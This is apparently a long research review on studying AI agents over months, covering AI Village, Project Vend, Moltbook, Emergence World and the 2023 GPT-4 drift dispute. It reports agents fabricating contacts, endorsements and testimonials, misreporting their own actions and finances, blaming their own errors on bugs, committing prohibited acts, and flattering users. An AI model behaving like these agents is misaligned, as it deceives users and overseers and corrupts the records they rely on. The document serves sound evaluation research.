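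Tekofsky's main conclusion is that agents improved a great deal during the year. OpenAI's o3 often abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets and made up resources such as a phone and a budget, while the later GPT-5.2 had done neither. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 chess matches and built 18 exhibits for a digital museum, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8 and built 8. These counts come from one copy of each model. The other findings are the impressions of people who watched for months, including the review's descriptions of whole model families, such as the claim that Claude agents exaggerate their achievements.

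Agents' evaluation awareness also changed during 2025. Early in the year, they occasionally wrote as if they were human and planned to attend events in person. By the end of the year, they more often wrote that they were in training or in a test, even after months in a real setting. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave the correct date and added "in this simulation".

The clearest effect of one agent on the others came from o3. While the group was planning its event in the park, o3 referred to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist. The other agents believed it, and each lost more than eight hours as a result. *The Best Lack All Conviction* reports that in late November most of the Village was again following o3, repairing software left over from October even though the assigned goal was blogging. A short test of o3 alone could have caught it inventing a contact list, but would not have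 measured how much time the other agents lost.

Tekofsky also mentions a few comparison runs, which are the closest thing the Village has to a control, though the review gives no figures for them. A single agent working on one of the Village's goals usually did about as well as the whole group. In a gaming contest without a shared chat, agents stayed with the first game they landed on, while agents in the Village had copied each other's choices and scored higher.

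### Counting false statements

In the autumn of 2025, Claude agents wrote roughly 300 error-filled emails. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

AI Digest traced how one of the false claims developed. Heifer International had declined to use a tool the agents had built to help people find benefits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the group that the charity had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The claim grew over tens of emails until agents were telling other charities that Heifer was rolling the tool out worldwide. Claude Opus 4.1's memory file contained both the rejection and the supposed endorsement, with nothing to reconcile them.

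In November the agents promoted a puzzle game, and most of them began with accurate emails. Made-up teachers, testimonials and user numbers appeared after about five to ten messages. This seems to depend more on repetition than on months of running, so a test with 20 emails in a row might have caught it within an afternoon, though a test with only one would probably have missed it.

AI Digest wrote that November that it had not noticed any case in which an agent stated an intention to lie and then lied. But Tekofsky reports that AI Digest systematically searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent stated that it would make something up and then did, for instance by reporting an action it had never taken. That is about one case in 1,700 summaries. Someone who read 100 summaries at random would have had a 6% chance of finding at least one case, and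 would have needed to read about 5,100 for a 95% chance.

Some of the 64 cases may date from after the November post, but probably not all of them do. So people who had watched for months probably missed a behaviour that was already in their logs.

The figure doesn't measure how often agents deceive people. The Claude agents' false emails were the Village's largest set of false claims, but AI Digest found no stated intention behind them, so a search for stated intentions would have missed them. The search also relied on summaries of the reasoning, which can leave out some of what the model wrote.

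### Outside observers and the Gemini agents

Kozobarich and Horwitz watched the Village for many hours and describe two of Google's models in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*. They have no connection with AI Digest and call their notes far from rigorous.

Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly blamed its own misclicks on software bugs and gave the supposed bugs elaborate names. It once led the group in a week of debugging, during which the agents documented 26 bugs. When the Village's director explained that most of the problems were user error, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded the correction in its memory as a momentous event with its own title. Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs, and nobody could. It then wrote in its memory that it had disproved the bugs, and left out the director's message.

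The most worrying observation is that the Claude agents gradually adopted these reports and stopped attempting some tasks. Tekofsky's review partly supports this, noting that Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints led other agents to doubt their own computers. But both accounts describe the same agents in the same run, so they confirm that the episode happened but don't show how often it would happen with other groups of agents.

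Kozobarich and Horwitz also noticed that the Gemini agents' displayed reasoning had taken on a relaxed, joking tone that did not match their messages. They suspect that a smaller model was rewriting the reasoning before viewers saw it. If they are right, people who look for signs of intent in the displayed reasoning are partly reading another model's words. This would also affect AI Digest's search for stated intentions.

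The most detailed case from 2026 concerns the same agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro. AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, published in July, describes the agent after more than 1,427 hours of running. By then it had written a manifesto about a hostile intelligence operating through its system. Staff asked the other agents to help. Several urged it not to dismantle its firewall, one suggested playing a game, and one told it that the adversary did not exist. After nine minutes it followed their advice and concluded that everything worked.

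The correction was in the agent's memory at the end of the day and a week later. The agent started accepting goals again, but it was no better at reaching them and went back to blaming bugs for its misclicks.

This is one conversation with one agent, and nobody ran it a second time without the advice. AI Digest's statistics page *Gemini 2.5 Pro* now lists 2,038 active hours and 358,414 computer actions for this agent, all from a single copy with a single memory. Tekofsky raises the same difficulty about an earlier episode, in which the agent noted a series of interface errors in its memory and then mistook its next misclick for another one. A fresh instance might never have started interpreting its mistakes this way.

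### The fundraiser, repeated with stronger models

In April 2026, AI Digest gave the agents the same goal the Village had started with a year earlier, raising money for charity. AI Digest (2026) told the agents it was keeping most of them out so that the group would resemble the original four. It also aimed for a similar number of working hours.

AI Digest reports that the first group raised $1,984 over 38 days, with $1,481 going to Helen Keller International and $503 to Malaria Consortium. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that the second group raised $510, about a quarter as much. Outsiders can easily check these totals. The agents' public donation page, *AI Village Turns 1*, by claude.opus.46.model, shows $505.

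Tekofsky does not think the newer models are worse at raising money. These models built several websites, a quiz and a promotional video. In 2025, viewers could follow the agents' progress and help them in the Village's chat. These viewers were the main source of donations. AI Digest has since closed the chat to humans, and a fundraiser run by AI agents is no longer a novelty. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote all but 190 of the 187,460 comments.

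AI Digest therefore changed the models and the audience at the same time, so the totals do not show how much each change affected the result. A benchmark would have kept the audience fixed, probably by simulating it, and might well have ranked the newer agents first. But it would not have shown that these agents spent their effort on an audience with no money to give.

The newer agents also made a false claim about their own history. On 10 April, gemini-3-1-pro (2026), in *FINAL COUNTDOWN*, announced that the team had beaten the previous year's benchmark of $232. The previous year's real figure was more than eight times as high. According to the timeline's summary, again written by a model, the director corrected the agents on day 378 of the project, in mid-April.

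### Project Vend, an observation run with the developer

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an outside company that tests AI agents, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In this experiment, called Project Vend, the agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people did the physical work.

The shop lost money. Customers talked the agent into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it paid. It also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Around 1 April it wrote that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

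Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025. Newer Claude models, better tools and a new division of work among additional agents had improved the shop's finances, although people could still persuade the agents to consider bad deals. Anthropic made these changes together, so nobody can credit the improvement to any one of them. Many customers were Anthropic employees who knew they were dealing with Claude and enjoyed testing it, which put the agent under more pressure than it would face in an ordinary shop.

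### The Moltbook archive

Moltbook is a social network on which most accounts belong to AI agents. The agents post, comment, vote and join communities, and no researcher sets them tasks. Gautam and colleagues compiled the platform's activity into the Moltbook Observatory Archive (2026). *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes the archive as covering several months and millions of interactions.

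Gautam and colleagues found spam that spread automatically and prompt injection campaigns. Agents also corrected other agents in some discussions, which Najarro and colleagues interpret as enforcing norms without anyone coordinating them. Old posts stay on the platform and can influence later ones, so a test that starts from an empty forum would miss some of that influence. A short test can show whether an agent obeys a planted instruction, but researchers can use the archive to help trace how far such an instruction spread.

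It is much harder to tell whether the archive shows the behaviour of the agents or of the people running them. People set up the agents, choose their models and write their instructions. An owner can also tell an agent what to post, or write the post and publish it under the agent's name. If 500 accounts repeat the same advert, the agents may have picked up the habit from each other or one person may be running all the accounts, and the public posts could look the same either way.

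Having millions of interactions makes sampling error tiny but doesn't solve this problem. To attribute a post to an agent, researchers would need to know which model wrote it and see the agent's instructions and private exchanges with its owner. In the Village, AI Digest sets the goals and publishes the chat, so outsiders can usually see what the agents were responding to. The archive is good evidence that certain things happen on a network of agents and their owners, but weaker evidence of what agents do when nobody is directing them.

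### Emergence World, the nearest thing to a controlled study

The Village can't be restarted from April 2025 with a different model in one agent's place, but researchers at the company Emergence AI built a simulation that allows this kind of comparison. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five towns of ten agents each. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Every town ran for 15 days with the same agent roles, rules, starting resources, weather and news.

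Agents died if they ran out of energy. Agents could trade credits, publish blog posts and propose laws, which needed 70% of the vote to pass. The rules prohibited punching other agents, stealing credits and burning down buildings, but agents had tools for doing all three. The software logged every action, so most of the results are counts.

| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Prohibited acts | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
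|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% of actions | 12 | 5 |
| All four models | 3 | 237 in total | 15 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% of actions | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% of actions | 0 | 0 |

The towns diverged early. Every agent in the Grok town was dead within four days, and Akkil and colleagues report that each town's final character was essentially settled within the first week. A one-hour benchmark would have missed these outcomes, but a one-week run would have shown most of them. The results therefore support watching groups of agents for days more than watching them for months.

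A few developments took longer to appear. The mixed town was the only one where prohibited acts rose quickly and then levelled off. On day 12, a Claude agent there published a statistical analysis of the town's aggression, with four predictions that others could later score.

The Claude town shows why the choice of measure matters. Its agents committed no prohibited acts, cast 332 votes and approved proposals 98% of the time. They also had the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told others it had no credits left and asked for one when the ledger showed it still had some.

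Akkil and colleagues found these cases by having an AI model flag possible deception and then checking each flag against the ledger and the logs. They confirmed 39 of the 81 flags. Fourteen were wrong, some because the model had flagged truthful reports of a theft or a fire as lies. The researchers could not check 17, and they set aside the other 11 because the agents had declared those cases to be experiments. An observer who relied only on the model's flags would have reported about twice as many deceptions as the evidence supports.

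Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up "several times", without giving the exact number, and report that the broad outcome was the same each time. Every figure in the table comes from one run per town, which they selected as representative, and they released the logs of those runs only. The repeated runs therefore give some support to the claim that the Grok town collapses and the Claude town stays stable, but not to the count of 18 deceptions. The ten agents in a town are also not ten independent tests, because they react to one another.

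Akkil and colleagues use the mixed town to argue that an agent's alignment depends partly on the agents around it, an effect they call normative drift. This is the boldest claim, and the evidence for it varies a lot between models.

- Claude agents committed 3 prohibited acts in 8,168 actions in the mixed town and none in their own. One agent committed all three. Suppose that exactly one of the 12 Claude agents in the two towns was going to break a rule wherever it lived. The chance that it would be one of the two in the mixed town is 2/12, or 17%, so this could easily be a coincidence.
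- Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions in the mixed town, compared with 4.6% in their own. This is a much larger change. However, the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and the figure from the Grok town covers a short period in which the whole population was dying.
- The three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 114, 102 and 3 prohibited acts. The same model in the same town could therefore produce very different records, and the least violent Gemini agent broke the rules less often than one of the GPT-5-mini agents.

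Akkil and colleagues present the study as an illustration and warn against using it to rank models. They chose cheaper models over each company's best ones because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive.

### Agents with no task

Goals and the threat of running out of energy both shape what agents do. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) removed both and made the study short enough to repeat. Szeider told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent had a persistent memory and could message a human operator, but it could not browse the web or run code. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent began every cycle with the notes it had written at the end of the last. Six models did three runs each, for a total of 18 runs.

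Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven, the agents set themselves projects. One o3 agent designed an ant-inspired search algorithm, wrote the code and found four bugs by working through it step by step. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. One Gemini agent incorrectly predicted its own next action. In the other seven, the agents wrote philosophy about their own nature.

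Runs of the same model tended to show the same pattern. All six runs of o3 and GPT-5 were labeled as projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 as philosophy. Grok 4 produced each pattern once, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each split between the two inward-looking patterns. Chance is a poor explanation for this consistency, because if the 18 labels were shuffled at random among the six models, three or more models would have a single pattern only about 1.2% of the time.

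There are other reasons to be careful. Szeider drew up the three categories from the same runs they describe. The settings also allowed little randomness in the models' choice of words, which makes repeated runs resemble each other. The operator's replies became part of the material too, and one Claude Opus agent built its closing reflections on the operator's remark about being mortal. The Claude and Gemini agents, which mostly studied themselves, sent an average of five to eight messages per run, compared with about two or fewer for the others.

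Szeider also notes that no agent asked for more capabilities or complained about the limits of its tools. Three of the runs used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that filled its memory in the Village with complaints about its tools and later wrote a manifesto about them. Three short runs are too few to rule out such behaviour, since a tendency that appears in 63% of runs would still have a 5% chance of being absent from all three. Length may also not be the main difference between these runs and the Village, since Szeider's agents had no buttons to misclick and no other agents to persuade.

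### Which findings have appeared more than once?

Four findings come from more than one project.

- Agents pass on false information, and it persists in their memories. In the Village this happened with the contact list and the Heifer claim, and the *Agents of Chaos* red team saw unsafe instructions spread from one agent to another. Kozobarich also describes an experiment on the "Mandela effect", a name for false memories that many people share. Researchers gave agents persuasive false evidence in group discussions, and the agents later repeated the claims as things they remembered. This is the best-supported of the four, because one of the sources is an experiment.
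- Models have habits that survive a change of setting. GPT-5 and o3 turned to projects in Szeider's runs and to spreadsheets in the Village. Claude agents overstated their success in the Village and their poverty in Emergence World, though these were different versions of Claude.
- Agents let preparation crowd out the goal. Village agents took five minutes to turn a scavenger hunt into a worldwide data project with a planned dashboard and 24 time zones. When the political scientist Andy Hall asked agents to write a constitution, it grew from 200 words to almost 10,000, and they spent more time debating the process than making policy. Kozobarich chose these cases to illustrate a pattern, so they give no indication of how common it is.
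- Agents write as if they had bodies. Both the Village and Project Vend recorded this in the spring of 2025. Tekofsky describes it as a trait of early-2025 agents, so it may already have faded.

The projects are not fully independent of each other, because most of them used models from the same few companies. Both the Village and the Vend shop, for example, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A behaviour that recurs across projects is not specific to one setting, but it may still come from one developer's training.

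Each of the other findings comes from a single setting. In the Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up a long-held false belief after nine minutes of advice, but nobody has reported a similar case elsewhere. Nobody has repeated the search that found 64 stated intentions to fabricate. The corrections between agents on Moltbook could be partly their owners' doing. Grok agents broke fewer rules alongside agents running other models, but that finding rests on three agents in a single published run, which Emergence AI could repeat with the same mixture.

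## When a system's behaviour changes over months, what has changed?

A dated record can show that an agent made more false reports in June than in April, but not why. Many things change over two months. For example, the AI Village's second fundraiser raised less than its first, but both the models and the audience were new, so there were at least two possible explanations. The cause matters because it determines the remedy. If the developer released a worse model, users may have to wait for a better one, but if the agent has filled its memory with mistakes, its owner can delete them the same day.

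### Seven possible causes

The table lists seven causes, the trace each usually leaves in a log, and a quick way to check for each cause. Several checks use a fixed probe, a short set of tasks that the observer gives the system in the same words each time. The observer should run the probe on a copy of the system, or in a session that the system does not save, so that the probe does not enter the system's memory.

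| Cause | Usual trace in the log | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| New weights behind the same product name | A sudden shift on one date, in fresh instances too, often across unrelated tasks | Run the probe on the old and new snapshots |
| Changed system instructions | A sudden shift on one date, in fresh instances too, often limited to one topic or habit | Run the same model with instructions the observer controls |
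| Changed tools | New error messages, or steps that appear or disappear | Run a probe that needs no tools |
| Accumulated state | A gradual shift, or a jump after the system saves a note; other copies do not share it | Run the probe on a fresh instance |
| Changed environment | A shift that follows an outside event, such as new users or a redesigned website | Replay the earlier inputs |
| The observer's own changed prompts | Prompts that grow longer, warmer or more leading over the months | Go back to the wording of the first week |
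| Chance | A shift that does not last | Repeat the probe many times on one day |

New weights and new instructions can change observed behaviour in nearly the same way, and the product name may stay the same in both cases. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes how users noticed in April 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to short-term user approval, and reversed the update within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, and an observer who checked it once a week could have missed the episode.

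The clearest cases of changed instructions come from Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which X users got a version of Grok with altered instructions. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Providers can also give different versions to different users, regions or account types, so two observers may be using different systems on the same day. If only one of them sees a shift, a difference in versions could explain it, as could accumulated state.

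Some causes affect each other. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a system's output can affect its next input. A user who gets curt answers may start asking shorter questions, which then get shorter answers. The log would show changes in both the prompts and the system, and the order of events would be the only clue to which change started the cycle.

It is easy to underestimate how much answers to identical requests can vary by chance. Models usually pick each token at random according to a set of probabilities. These probabilities also fluctuate, because servers process many users' requests together and may send successive requests to different processors. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities of the possible replies fluctuated around an average.

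Small counts add further noise. Suppose an agent makes false reports at a constant rate of 20% of sessions, and an observer checks 20 sessions a month. The standard error of the difference between two months is √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8/20), or 12.6 percentage points. Chance alone could easily produce a rise from 2 false reports to 6.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In the early summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had got worse. That July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm it by comparing the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers such as 17077 were prime fell from 98% to 2%. Fortune reported this result in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple…* (Confino, 2023).

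The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that called every number prime would have scored 100%, and one that called none prime would have scored zero. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 had moved in the opposite direction. Much of GPT-4's apparent decline therefore came from the choice of test numbers.

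They found a similar problem in the programming test. The June version of GPT-4 put extra text around its code. Chen and colleagues had checked only whether the whole output would run, so they counted these answers as failures whether or not the code was correct.

Chen and colleagues then revised their paper and tested 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 labelled 98.7% of the numbers composite, which gives a score of about 50% on a balanced test regardless of how well the model can identify primes. It got only about 2.4% of the primes right, so the first version of the paper had found a real collapse, but in how often the model answered "prime".

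The two teams still disagreed about the March version. Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and found the reasoning mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor found that it usually listed the divisors it needed to check and then skipped to a conclusion without dividing.

The choice of composites may explain much of this disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composites have a prime factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded those to prevent shortcuts such as checking the last digit. A model that recognised multiples of 2 and 5 and called every other number prime would score about 84% on the revised test, almost exactly the March score, but would get every one of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites wrong. This does not prove that GPT-4 worked that way, but it shows that a model could score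 84% by checking only the last digit.

The difference between capability and behaviour was central to the dispute. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, and behaviour is what it does with a particular prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which takes months for the largest models and is not repeated. Developers regularly adjust its behaviour by fine-tuning, a much cheaper form of further training that can bring out or suppress a capability.

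One change in behaviour accounts for much of the drop. Chen and colleagues had asked the models to think step by step. In March GPT-4 did so, with answers averaging 638 characters, but in June its answers averaged 4. The paper also gives GPT-4's accuracy without that instruction:

| | Without "think step by step" | With "think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| March version | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| June version | 51.0% | 51.1% |

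The two versions were 8.6 points apart without the instruction and 32.9 points apart with it, because only the March version improved. The main finding is that a common instruction had stopped having an effect on the June version.

In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they had found no evidence of lost capability, but that users needed slightly different prompts to bring it out. A model that fails on one prompt may still succeed on another, and one success is enough to show that it still has the capability. An observer who reports a lost capability should therefore list the other prompts they tried.

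The distinction doesn't help someone whose software depends on a prompt that has stopped working. OpenAI acknowledged on 20 July that performance might have got worse on some tasks, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Sceptics suggested that users had the impression of decline because people notice more of a model's limitations the longer they use it. Few users would have had a fixed probe from March that they could repeat in June to check.

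### How often hosted models change

Researchers could examine the GPT-4 claim because OpenAI still offered both snapshots, which it kept available for only a few months. More recent work suggests that a dated snapshot keeps less constant than its name implies. When a model runs on a provider's servers, the provider can change the safety filters, software and hardware around it without changing the weights.

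Ristea and Mavroudis tracked a code that OpenAI attached to some responses to identify the set-up that had produced them. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 codes from six model names, always with the same prompt, settings and account. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes. Even the most consistent, a snapshot dated May 2024, returned its most common code only 18.8% of the time.

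This is evidence that the set-ups changed, but it doesn't show that behaviour did. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers, and two servers with different codes might give equally good answers. The code is also becoming less useful to observers, since OpenAI has marked it as obsolete and left it out of its newer interface.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes in the output itself. Every hour for more than four months, they sent a very short prompt to 189 hosted models from ten providers and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of the models. All but three were to models with publicly available weights, which several companies may host in different ways.

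Fireworks had 2.2 suspected changes per hosted model per year, and Chutes had 0.8. If changes arrive at random and at a steady rate, a model observed for three months has a 42% chance of changing at least once at Fireworks's rate and an 18% chance at Chutes's.

Chauvin and colleagues used a permutation test to separate real changes from ordinary fluctuation. They took one set of responses from before a possible change and another from after it, and measured the gap between their average log probabilities. They then pooled the responses, split them at random into two groups and measured the gap again, repeating this many times. If only 1% of the random splits give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01, and chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

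At GPT-4.1's prices, running this check every hour costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeating a small algebra benchmark. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning. However, only 23% of the hosted models that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through the gateway OpenRouter provided the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that uses only the replies. It searches for prompts where tiny changes to a model noticeably alter the replies, and costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives.

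Neither method identifies what changed, and a switch to new processors could trigger a detection as easily as new weights. The methods are useful to an observer because they date the change. If an agent starts making false reports on 9 May and the detector found a change on 8 May, something the provider changed may be the cause. If the detector found nothing all month, the agent's memory and surroundings become more likely causes.

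### A study whose system changed under it

*Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (Çögenli, 2026) uses a record in which several of the seven causes overlap. The record contains 843 turns of conversation from 3 April to 20 July 2026, in which Çögenli built a mobile app with a commercial AI assistant. Çögenli later gave the record to Claude and ChatGPT separately and developed a research paper with each. The limitations section of the ChatGPT paper, which Çögenli published as a supplement, includes the sentence "The focal AI system changed over the study period" but gives no date or version. The main article does not repeat the warning.

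The change matters for any claim about how the original collaboration developed, but it does not undermine the main comparison, because Claude and ChatGPT both worked from the same finished record. During those months Çögenli also updated a memory document from version 2.0 to 4.4 and, in the second of five sessions, added a file of rules for the assistant.

The Claude paper, also a supplement, considered one such claim by counting "repairs", or corrections of mistaken accounts of earlier work. Repairs fell from 0.49 per thousand words in the first session to 0.23, 0.07 and zero in the next three, then rose to 0.30 in the last. A natural reading of the initial decline is that the memory document was working as intended.

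But the sessions had also become shorter, from 288 turns to 48. Five of the seven repairs in the first session came in its final quarter, which suggests that mistakes built up as the conversation got longer. This fits research cited in the Claude paper, which found that models retrieve information less accurately from the middle of a long context. Elapsed time seems to matter less than the number of turns, since the conversation once resumed after about fifty days without any special effort to restore its context.

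When Çögenli compared only the first 70 turns of each session, the rates were 0.33, 0.47, 0.06, zero and 0.15, and the steady decline disappeared. Çögenli dropped the claim, which was reasonable with only 14 repairs in the whole record. The last three sessions still had lower rates than the first two. The memory document, the rules, a newer model or chance could each explain the difference, and without the date of the system change, nobody can check whether it coincided with the drop.

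### Separating the version from the memory

An observer who can copy a system's memory and still has access to the old snapshot can separate two of these causes, the change of snapshot and the accumulated memory, with a two-by-two design. The observer runs the same probe on the old and new snapshots, each with and without the memory, and keeps the instructions, tools and inputs the same. The figures below are invented and give the share of runs that end in a false report.

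| Invented figures | Without the memory | With the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Old snapshot | 10% | 28% |
| New snapshot | 12% | 45% |

Each effect is a difference from the old snapshot without the memory:

- version alone: 12 − 10 = 2 points
- memory alone: 28 − 10 = 18 points
- the combination: 45 − (10 + 2 + 18) = 15 points

The last figure is the interaction, the part of the rise that appears only when the new version reads the old notes. For example, the new version might give more weight to a note that users dislike long lists of caveats.

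Someone who only watched this agent would have seen two of the four numbers. The agent made false reports 10% of the time at the start, with the old snapshot and an empty memory, and 45% of the time two months later, with the new snapshot and a full memory. An observer who noticed the new release would probably have blamed it for the whole 35-point rise, although changing the snapshot alone adds only 2 points. If the observer had missed the release, they would have concluded that the agent had deteriorated with experience, without seeing that the same memory gives only 28% with the old snapshot.

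The four numbers also help in choosing a remedy. Going back to the old snapshot would lower the rate from 45% to 28%, and clearing the memory instead would lower it to 12%. Those reductions add up to 50 points, more than the whole rise, because both include the 15-point interaction.

An interaction takes many runs to measure because it combines the errors of all four rates. With 100 runs per cell, its standard error is about 8 points, so an estimate of 15 points could still be due to chance. The 18-point memory effect has a standard error of 5.4 points and would be clearly distinguishable from chance. With 400 runs per cell, the interaction's standard error falls to 4 points.

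The size of the interaction also depends on the assumption that the separate effects are additive. If they multiplied instead, the expected rate for the new snapshot with the memory would be 10% × 1.2 × 2.8, or about 34%, and only 11 points would remain unexplained. More importantly, all the runs use one agent's memory, so they can show only what this folder of notes does. Another agent's notes might have no effect.

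### Experiments on one running system

Sometimes an observer has only one copy of a system. Psychologists and doctors face the same problem when they test a treatment on one person, and two of their experimental designs can also be used on AI systems.

In an ABAB design, the researcher measures behaviour under normal conditions (A), introduces a change (B), withdraws it and then restores it. Suppose the change is a new search tool, and the rate of false reports in the four phases is 10%, 30%, 11% and 29%. Any rival explanation has to account for all three changes in the rate. A model update could explain the first rise, but it could not easily explain why the rate fell when the researcher removed the tool and rose again when the tool came back.

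The design relies on the system returning to its earlier state when the researcher withdraws the change. A system with memory may not do so, a problem known as carry-over. During the first B phase, for example, the agent might write in its notes that search results need no checking. If the note stays after the researcher removes the tool, false reports could remain near 30% in the second A phase. The researcher would then see a rise but no fall, the same pattern as if a model update had arrived on the same day as the tool.

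Restoring a saved copy of the memory before each phase removes the carry-over, but the study then becomes four short trials with the same starting point instead of one continuous history. For systems that learn by changing their weights, the researcher would have to restore the weights as well. The researcher's own memory can also carry over. Çögenli finished the work with Claude before starting with ChatGPT, and acknowledges that experience with Claude may have influenced the work with ChatGPT.

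A researcher who randomises the date of a change does not need to withdraw the change later. Before the study begins, the researcher lists the possible dates, say days 21 to 40 of a 60-day observation, and draws one at random. They also decide in advance how to measure the effect, for instance as the average daily rate of false reports after the change minus the average before it.

Suppose the draw gives day 33. At the end, the researcher calculates the difference for day 33, and then for each of the other 19 dates as if the change had happened then. If the change had no effect, the record would have been the same whichever date was drawn, so day 33 has the same 1 in 20 chance as any other date of giving the largest difference. If it does give the largest, the p-value is 0.05, the smallest that 20 possible dates allow. If it gives the second-largest, the p-value is 0.10.

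Using more dates or more systems lowers the smallest possible p-value. With 40 dates, the minimum would be 0.025. Two separate agents, each with its own draw from 20 dates, would give 400 equally likely pairs of dates and a minimum of 0.0025.

Drawing the start date at random also avoids a problem with ordinary permutation tests. They shuffle individual days as if they were interchangeable, but an agent with a memory tends to behave much as it did the day before. This test keeps the days in order and varies only the start date. A slow upward drift would raise the difference for every possible date, so it would not make the date the researcher drew stand out.

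A slow effect is harder to detect. If the agent takes a week to fill its notes with bad advice, the largest difference may fall on day 40 instead of day 33, and the test will miss a real effect. The design also works only for changes the researcher controls, such as a new tool, a new instruction or access to a memory folder. Outside researchers can't choose a new model's release date at random, so they have to compare snapshots to measure the effect of a new version.

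## How can a lone observer be misled?

Results from an ABAB design or a randomised start date are only as reliable as the records they are based on. A lone observer writes the prompts, chooses which replies to pursue and what to record, and interprets the results. Each step can slightly distort the record, and even an honest, careful observer may not notice.

### The system picks up cues

Chatbots are good at working out what their users want to hear. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, traces this to their training. A model first learns to predict text, which teaches it to infer a lot about a writer from small clues. Developers then train it on people's ratings of its replies. The resulting model can infer that a particular user would enjoy talking to a newly conscious machine, and play that part. The essay quotes someone who adopted the working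 assumption that the chatbot was conscious and ended up in a mental health facility. This person realised only afterwards that they had asked leading questions and received leading answers.

The essay argues from anecdotes, but researchers have measured part of the process. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Shomik Jain and colleagues (2025) used two weeks of conversations from 38 people to test how a user's history affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. The history usually made models more agreeable. The largest increases came from user profiles like those a chatbot's memory feature stores, and reached 45% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. An observer who talks to one system for a year gives it a much longer history, though the effect may not keep growing at the same pace.

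The classic case of unwitting cueing is Clever Hans, a horse that drew crowds in Berlin in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers to arithmetic problems. Its owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught it to calculate. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions without knowing the answers, the horse almost always failed. It also failed when it could not see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that people tensed slightly while they waited and relaxed when the taps reached the right number, and that the horse stopped when they relaxed. Even after he knew this, he found it hard not to give the signal.

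Von Osten meant well and still cued his horse without knowing it, and a well-meaning person who questions a chatbot can do the same. With a chatbot, though, the cues are in the text, so anyone can look for them later if the log includes the prompts. Asking the system whether it is just being agreeable does not help. *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT* mentions a conversation in which GPT-4o agreed with a user that it agreed too much.

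### The record drifts towards the striking

People also prefer agreeable answers. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again.

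An observer who prefers striking replies will continue the conversations that produce them. Suppose that 10 of 100 opening questions get a striking reply, and that the observer pursues each of these for five more replies and drops the rest immediately. The log then contains 90 dull replies and 60 from the conversations that began with a striking one, so 10% of the openings account for 40% of the log. Continuing these conversations also changes the system's behaviour, because the striking reply stays in the context and makes another in the same style more likely.

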